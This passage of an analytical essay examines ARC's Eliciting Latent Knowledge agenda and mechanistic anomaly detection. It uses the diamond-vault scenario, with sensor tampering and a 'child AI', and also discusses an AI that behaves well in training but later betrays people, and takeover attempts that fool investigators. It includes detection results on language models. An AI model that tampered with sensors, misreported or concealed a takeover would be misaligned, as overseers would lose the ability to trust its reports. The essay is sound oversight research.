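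The reply therefore works well when the predictor has detected a problem, but it is less helpful when the reporter says that everything is fine. Suppose the diamond really is in the vault, with V active and T inactive. The predictor would be in the same state if the stone were moissanite, so someone has to decide which replicas matter before we can say whether the predictor knows that the diamond is there. If every conceivable replica matters, no predictor ever knows that a diamond is safe and the reporter should never say "yes", but if no replica matters, "yes" tells the owner very little.

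Probabilities don't make this decision for us, because the right probability depends on which plans we count. Suppose that in training, 999 out of every 1,000 plans that put the predictor in this state left the real diamond in place. The reporter could then give a 99.9% chance that the diamond is still there. But the vault's AI searches for plans that people will rate highly, and it may be easier to fool the tester with moissanite than to keep a skilled thief out. Among the plans it chooses that put the predictor in the same state, the diamond might be safe in only 500 of every 1,000, so the right probability for those plans would be 50%. This difference doesn't depend on interests, but we can't find it by examining the predictor's state. The specification would have to define which plans the probability covers.

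### Quick swaps and slow ones

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid hard cases by asking only about clear ones. A footnote in their report contrasts two undetectable robberies. In one, a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one. In the other, someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. The quick swap is clearly robbery. After the slow replacement, the vault still contains a diamond, but it is hard to say whether that is the diamond the owner put there. Narrow elicitation covers only the first kind of case, so a reporter that said the diamond was still there after the slow replacement wouldn't count as a failure.

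In other borderline cases, they ask why a thing looks the way it does. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, but in that minute someone replaced it one tiny piece at a time. It may be unclear whether it is the same chair, but it is plainly wrong to say it looks the same because nothing happened to it. Similarly, it may be unclear whether something an AI assembles from scratch is a strawberry, but it certainly didn't grow on a strawberry plant.

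They apply this even to concepts that are badly mistaken. If ten people fall ill after a party, an AI talking to people who believe in miasma should say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern they have noticed. But if the ten fell ill because a terrorist got the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI shouldn't say that miasma was present.

They don't expect the AI to explain everything. They would accept "chance" as the explanation if tiny machines in Bob's brain made him choose 7 when someone asked for a random number, since people had no better explanation before. But if part of his brain were missing and a machine made him say that the capital of France is Paris, the AI would be wrong to say that he learned this at school.

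These examples largely specify the questioner's interest in advance. Christiano and colleagues write that when people look safe on camera, they want to know the causal history behind it. They also list histories that a reporter should be able to distinguish from the ordinary one. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The people on screen might be automata, or actors playing happy people, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. This is a much better specification than "keep the diamond safe", because it includes the alternatives that matter. It is still incomplete, since their list ends with "and so on".

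The restriction to clear cases removes ambiguity about whether the diamond is still there, but not about what the predictor knows. The slow replacement is unclear because of the word "diamond", so a predictor could track every atom and still leave us unsure how to answer. Anyone who saw the quick swap would agree that the diamond was gone. But if the only relevant state is V, we can say either that the predictor wrongly takes the diamond to be there or that it never represented the diamond at all. Egan's challenge is about this second kind of ambiguity.

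ARC deals with it by also requiring that the predictor clearly knew better. This requirement is enough to refute proposals. If a predictor uses a state like T to predict Friday's footage correctly, but its reporter answers that the diamond is in the vault, the reporter has failed on any sensible view of what T is about. Christiano and colleagues say that every approach they know of has counterexamples as clear as this, and that reaching the point where people could argue about whether the AI "really knew" would already be significant progress.

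The restriction isn't enough to show that a method works, because we would have to check every predictor, including those for which it is unclear what they know, and ARC's wording sets no requirement for the reporter in those cases. Such cases may not be rare. If the reporter's answers affect how people rate plans, the vault's AI will favour plans that get a "yes", whether the diamond is safe or the predictor has failed to register that it isn't. So I think the restriction answers Egan where the predictor's knowledge is already obvious, and assumes an answer everywhere else.

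Christiano and colleagues also argue that we may not need answers in unclear cases. By the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so we can reject the plan. The vault's owner could likewise reject any plan that might replace the diamond's atoms. But this works only if the reporter warns the owner that the case is unclear, and a reporter that reads V as being about the diamond would not do so after a quick swap.

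### A predictor that stops tracking the diamond

*Is ELK enough?*, an essay based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a predictor that tests these distinctions. Suppose a plan tampers with all the sensors so that from then on they receive the data they would have received if the AI had done nothing. The essay calls this "going into the matrix". Nothing that happens to the real diamond afterwards can affect the predictor's observations.

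A predictor that already has a variable for the diamond could reuse it for the diamond in the false footage, which behaves just as the real one would have if nobody had done anything. This would be more efficient than tracking both diamonds, but the predictor would no longer track the real one. The essay concludes that even a perfect direct translator would then report that the diamond was in the vault, whatever had happened to the real one. The essay doesn't present this design as likely, but a worst-case method has to deal with it.

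The conclusion depends on a choice of gloss. There are at least three ways to translate the variable:

- It is always about the real diamond, so it becomes false if someone steals the diamond after the tampering.
- It is always about the diamond that the cameras show, so the predictor never represented the real one, even in easy cases.
- It is about the real diamond until the tampering and about the footage afterwards.

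The essay assumes the first translation, which produces the false "yes". Under the third, a direct translator would report that the predictor had stopped tracking the diamond. All three fit the variable's behaviour as long as nobody has tampered with the sensors.

ARC's reply about differing states helps here because, after the tampering, the variable no longer changes when a plan affects the real diamond. That is a good reason to stop treating the variable as being about that diamond. The predictor also needs a record that it can safely reuse the variable. The essay similarly says that the predictor must know about the tampering, so the owner could ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. But the predictor has no state that depends on whether a thief then took the real diamond, so it cannot report whether that happened.

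The right question is harder to find in the essay's second example, where the plan builds a "child AI" that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the child AI will do, but it can foresee that the footage will look normal, just as you can't predict Magnus Carlsen's next move but can predict that you will lose. The predictor therefore might not determine whether the child AI tampers with the sensors, and a truthful answer about the tampering might be unavailable. The owner would then have to ask whether the plan involves building an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

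In both examples, some question would reveal the problem, and the essay doesn't claim that there must always be another example that needs a new question. But each time, the owner has to ask about something further removed from the diamond. The owner's interest in the diamond stays the same throughout, but knowing that interest isn't enough to know to ask about child AIs. So if we fix the questioner's interest in advance, whoever writes the specification must either foresee all these questions or require the reporter to volunteer the answers.

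A commenter objected that ARC never promised to reveal what an AI doesn't know, and that an AI can't use facts it doesn't know to carry out a hidden plan. The essay's author answered that the planner might know things that the predictor doesn't. Another commenter agreed that this would be dangerous, comparing it to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. They also suggested building the predictor, the planner and the reporter as small parts of one network that share most of its computation, so that the reporter would have access to what the planner knows. The author accepted that the examples wouldn't apply to such a system, and described the essay as a result about how hard ELK is without access to the planner.

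Giving the reporter access to the planner would also give us more evidence about content, because a planner acts on its states and a pure predictor doesn't. But this evidence might not show that the states represent the diamond itself. In ARC's basic design, the planner succeeds when people rate the predicted footage highly. If we assign contents by asking what explains a system's success, as Shea does, a state that guides this planner may well mean that a person watching would say the diamond is there.

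## Checking for the usual mechanism without saying what the model knows

Most of the difficulties with the vault came from having to say what some state of the predictor means. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano proposed a method that might not require this. We find out how the predictor normally comes to predict a picture of the diamond, then check whether it made a new prediction in the same way. If it didn't, the owner rejects the plan, regardless of what the predictor knows.

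### The usual reason for a picture

The method starts with trusted data, which are situations where the footage shows the diamond only because the diamond is really there. The predictor's output in these situations follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and the image hardly changes from one frame to the next.

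The next step is to explain why the predictor produces this pattern. Christiano wants an explanation that refers only to the weights and the inputs, not to how training made the predictor match reality. He calls this explanation π. When the predictor later predicts a diamond on camera for a new plan, we ask whether π explains that prediction too.

The content of π depends on how the predictor works. A simple predictor might have a built-in list of objects that stay the same unless something disturbs them. A more complex one might simulate light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose the complex predictor simulates a thief swapping the diamond for a fake between two frames. The usual explanation doesn't apply because the atoms have changed, and the image looks stable because the thief studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in the same way. It also doesn't apply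 if the thief feeds the cameras false images, because the cameras are then no longer recording light from the pedestal.

Formally, let *f* be a function that runs the predictor on an input and scores one property of its output, such as how clearly the footage shows a diamond. Let *D* be the trusted dataset, E[*f*] the average of *f* on *D*, and *x\** a new input. The question is how much of the deviation *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] arises for the same reasons that *f* varies on *D*.

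Suppose 60% of the trusted plans keep the diamond safe and score 1, while the rest let a thief take it in plain view and score 0. The average is 0.6, and the scores vary only with whether the diamond stays. A new plan scores 1, so its deviation from the average is 0.4. If the diamond stays in place, the usual reason accounts for all of that deviation. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the diamond's removal should lower the score by 0.6, but the fake raises it by 1. The deviation is still 0.4, and the usual reason accounts for none of it. Christiano warns that real explanations won't divide into sums this neatly.

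Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, this method flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. It can therefore flag an ordinary-looking plan and pass a bizarre one that the predictor processes normally.

### Arguments weaker than proofs

Nobody expects to prove from a complicated predictor's weights that a diamond in the vault now will probably still be there a moment later. ARC therefore wants to explain models with *heuristic arguments*. These give numerical estimates without rigorous justification, and new information can overturn them. People making these arguments typically assume that two things are independent until someone points out a connection.

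For example, suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond in 60% of the trusted cases. If we assume the cameras are independent, we estimate that both show it in 36% of cases. The true figure is 60%, because both cameras point at the same stone. An argument that includes this connection gives the right answer. ARC hypothesizes that whenever a simple estimate is too far off for chance to explain, there is some structure like this to find. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed formalizing such reasoning, partly in the hope of defining a "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

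These explanations are meant for an algorithm to use in estimating the network's behaviour, not for people to read. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

### What people still have to choose

This method seems to fit Egan's view very well. It relies on functions, structures and causes, which belong to the theory proper, and π need not mention diamonds. In Egan's view, a gloss helps people connect a theory with the question that interested them, but here nobody reads the theory. People need the concept of a diamond to assemble the trusted data, but they apply it to vaults, not to the predictor's states, so they don't have to choose among the diamond, camera and viewer glosses.

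They have to choose which regularity to explain. If they ask only why a single frame contains a sparkling patch, the usual reason is that light reflects off a stone on the pedestal, which is also true when the stone is a good fake. To catch the swap, they have to ask why the stone looks the same from one frame to the next.

They also have to decide how finely to distinguish explanations. In an example from Christiano's appendix, nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. Then a thief tries, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The defence is normal if the usual explanation is that the cameras show the diamond because it stays in place. It is abnormal if the usual explanation also includes the fact that nobody tries to take the diamond. The table adds an even coarser explanation.

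| Plan | Something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal | The diamond stays in place | Nobody tries to take the diamond, so it stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to take it | usual | usual | usual |
| The AI stops a thief | usual | usual | unusual |
| A thief swaps it for a fake | usual | unusual | unusual |

All three explanations are true of the trusted data, so we can't use the data to choose between them. The owner wants the middle one, while an insurer who wants to hear about every attempted robbery would prefer the one on the right. If we used the coarsest explanation, we wouldn't flag the swap, just as the camera gloss counts the predictor's state as accurate after a swap. We avoided making a choice about content, but we face it again when we decide what counts as the same explanation.

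Deciding which causes count as the usual mechanism is still an easier choice to face, because we can give examples of acceptable and unacceptable causes without any theory of what the predictor's states represent. But the examples have to cover situations that nobody has seen. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at ARC, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any natural boundary would count this as the usual mechanism but exclude tampering with the cameras. He even expects false alarms when a robber uses a different type of drill. His colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, but he isn't sure they really disagreed, since nobody had a specific algorithm to discuss.

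Christiano also hopes to catch an AI that behaves well during training and turns on people later. He expects its answers to depend during training on its beliefs about the world and afterwards on its strategy, so the mechanisms would differ. Matolcsi points out that such an AI might behave well and later betray people for the same reason, that each helps it gain power at the time, in which case a coarse explanation would miss the betrayal.

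### Drawing the line with numbers and sensors

Christiano's method avoids listing the good reasons by hand. The owner only needs to be confident that bad reasons, such as tampering, account for less than a small fraction ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases might then be the complete set of good ones. If even one such set fails to explain a new prediction, the method flags the prediction as suspicious.

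Suppose that in 95% of the trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to take it, in 4.9% because the AI stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because of unnoticed tampering. If ε is 1%, a set of reasons that explains at least 99% of the cases has to include the first two but can leave out tampering, so the method accepts a stopped theft and flags tampering. If stopped thefts made up only 0.5% of the trusted cases and undisturbed diamonds 99.4%, a set could also leave out stopped thefts, and the method would flag them too.

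The result also depends on how we divide up the reasons. Suppose we split "nobody tried to take it" in the original example into 100 equally common versions, perhaps according to the lighting. Each version accounts for 0.95% of the cases, so a set of reasons can leave one out and still explain 99.05%. The method would then flag an uneventful afternoon with the omitted lighting. Christiano gives a similar example with a billion kinds of object permanence. He considers such false alarms manageable, because we could make ε smaller or have the AI choose plans that succeed for the usual mixture of reasons. But he says the method depends crucially on which divisions it allows. If the network's structure determined the right divisions, they wouldn't have to depend on anyone's interests, but nobody has shown that it does.

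Another of his ideas uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe, just as they do when nobody tries to take it. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings agree for a different reason. We could therefore look for the earliest point that the causal histories of the two normal readings share, and check whether the new case passes through it. This would pick out the middle explanation in the table by its place in the causal structure, without consulting the owner. The choice of sensors still matters, because if both were cameras that checked only the stone's appearance, the shared point might be the presence of something that looks like a diamond.

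Matolcsi describes another proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. If we removed half of an honest AI's actions, the diamond might get stolen, but all the cameras would show the same empty pedestal. If we removed half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera might show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. The proposal can fail when a robber is trying to hack the cameras and an honest AI is defending them. If we removed half of the AI's defences, some cameras would get hacked and others wouldn't, so the AI would appear to be tampering. Matolcsi says that ARC had no solution to this, and that he never saw how explanations would help carry out the proposal.

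ARC often studies a simpler version, in which an anomaly is any case where a fast model's answer differs from that of a slower, trusted model. This settles what counts as an anomaly, but only by taking the trusted model's answers as the standard. Matolcsi doubts that it makes anomalies much easier to find. A good chess program and a search of every possible game may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the parts of one to the parts of the other.

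### A theft that leaves the explanation intact

The check would approve a theft if the diamond were gone but still appeared on camera for the usual reason. Christiano thinks this may be impossible. He argues that the usual explanation fails even if the thief leaves a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally, the atoms keep their arrangement because disturbances are too small to change it. The swap is an enormous disturbance, which the thief carefully plans so that the arrangement ends up the same. If a thief did keep the diamond appearing for the usual reason, Christiano suggests defining the thief's action as "not stealing the diamond".

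In Egan's terms, this amounts to choosing a gloss for "the diamond is safe" and applying it everywhere. The choice is sensible if the vault's history is the usual one, since then nothing has happened to the diamond. But π explains the predictor's computation, and two different histories can lead to the same computation. For example, a predictor that can't tell moissanite from diamond may predict the footage in the usual way after a thief takes the diamond and leaves moissanite in its place. We can't sensibly call the swap "not stealing", so Christiano's definition works only when the predictor's computation reflects the relevant events in the vault.

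The predictor could also contain two different mechanisms that no fast method can tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test *n*, we pick a smaller number *a*, divide *aⁿ* by *n*, and see whether the remainder is *a*. With *a* = 2, the number 7 passes, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. The number 9 fails, because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8. Every prime passes whichever *a* we pick, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560.

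Someone who knew only the Fermat test might use it to define "prime" and ask an AI for a large prime with some rare property. If that property was more common among Carmichael numbers, the AI might well return one of those. Similarly, a planner that searches for footage of a safe diamond may find a plan that tampers with the footage if tampering is easier than guarding the diamond. Mathematicians now have fast tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but for many years they had only the Fermat test.

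Christiano knew of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that no fast test could tell apart. But he gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. If they can't, the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" which mechanism is at work, so this might not count as a failure under ARC's original statement of ELK. Christiano doesn't want to excuse it on those grounds while "knowledge" is so vague, because the AI could still do enormous harm.

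### Alice, Bob and their shortcuts

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the idea on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". They then fitted detectors to the models' behaviour on easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob questions among harder ones.

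Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob question as more anomalous than a random Alice question, averaged over many detectors. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
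| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic and inconsistently for everything else. Some of Llama's low scores mean little, because it failed to learn Bob's behaviour on tasks such as hemispheres and science questions. But it did learn Bob's behaviour for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but probably need to improve before high-stakes use.

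One result on Mistral is encouraging for Christiano. A detector that compared activations with those of nearby trusted examples scored 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.81 where they would differ, so it wasn't relying only on wrong answers. A detector for the vault would also need to work when the output looks right, since a good fake produces the expected picture.

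But the detector may have been responding to the names instead of the reasoning. In an earlier version of the task, all the normal questions mentioned Alice and all the anomalous ones mentioned Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors were relying on this, so they used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names out of the trusted data. Detection got worse on most tasks. An unfamiliar name changes what happens inside the model, but the researchers were looking for a different change, and nothing in the original trusted data showed that a change of name was irrelevant.

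These experiments are only a rough test of Christiano's proposal, because none of the detectors had an explanation like π. Most measured how far a model's activations were from those on the trusted questions. Others estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer, which is closer to examining how the model produced it. These did worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors did not.

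### What ARC is working on now

ARC still has this aim, but most of its work is now on the explanations themselves. In 2025 it adopted the more concrete goal of reasoning from a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs we try, and a simple heuristic argument suggests an average of 0. Someone relying on the sample would estimate an average of 1. Someone using ARC's approach would count those hundred outputs but assume nothing about the rest without a structural reason. ARC mainly wants to use this approach to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing.

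Researchers have made progress on simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that beats sampling for wide layered networks with random, untrained weights. Trained networks are harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Of the three that ARC discusses, it fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

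*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner", and says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher can't say how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC's home page still presents the current research as the most promising approach to the agenda set out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

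Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he still believes that mechanistic explanations will help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what we observe, but that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. He thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. In the comments, he describes the hope of defining the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain observable regularities, and calls his reasons for thinking this should work "far from a complete story". Another commenter objected that we couldn't learn from a complete account of a model's computation which distinctions in it matter to people.

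For now, ARC can avoid much of this problem by asking about things people could observe. Christiano says its methods would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. Instead, we could ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. That question needs no gloss on the model's states. But it only covers what investigators would see, so a takeover that fooled them would get a reassuring answer, just as a good fake gets one from the human simulator. Christiano accepts this and says ARC would eventually have to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of our observations, not just the observations.
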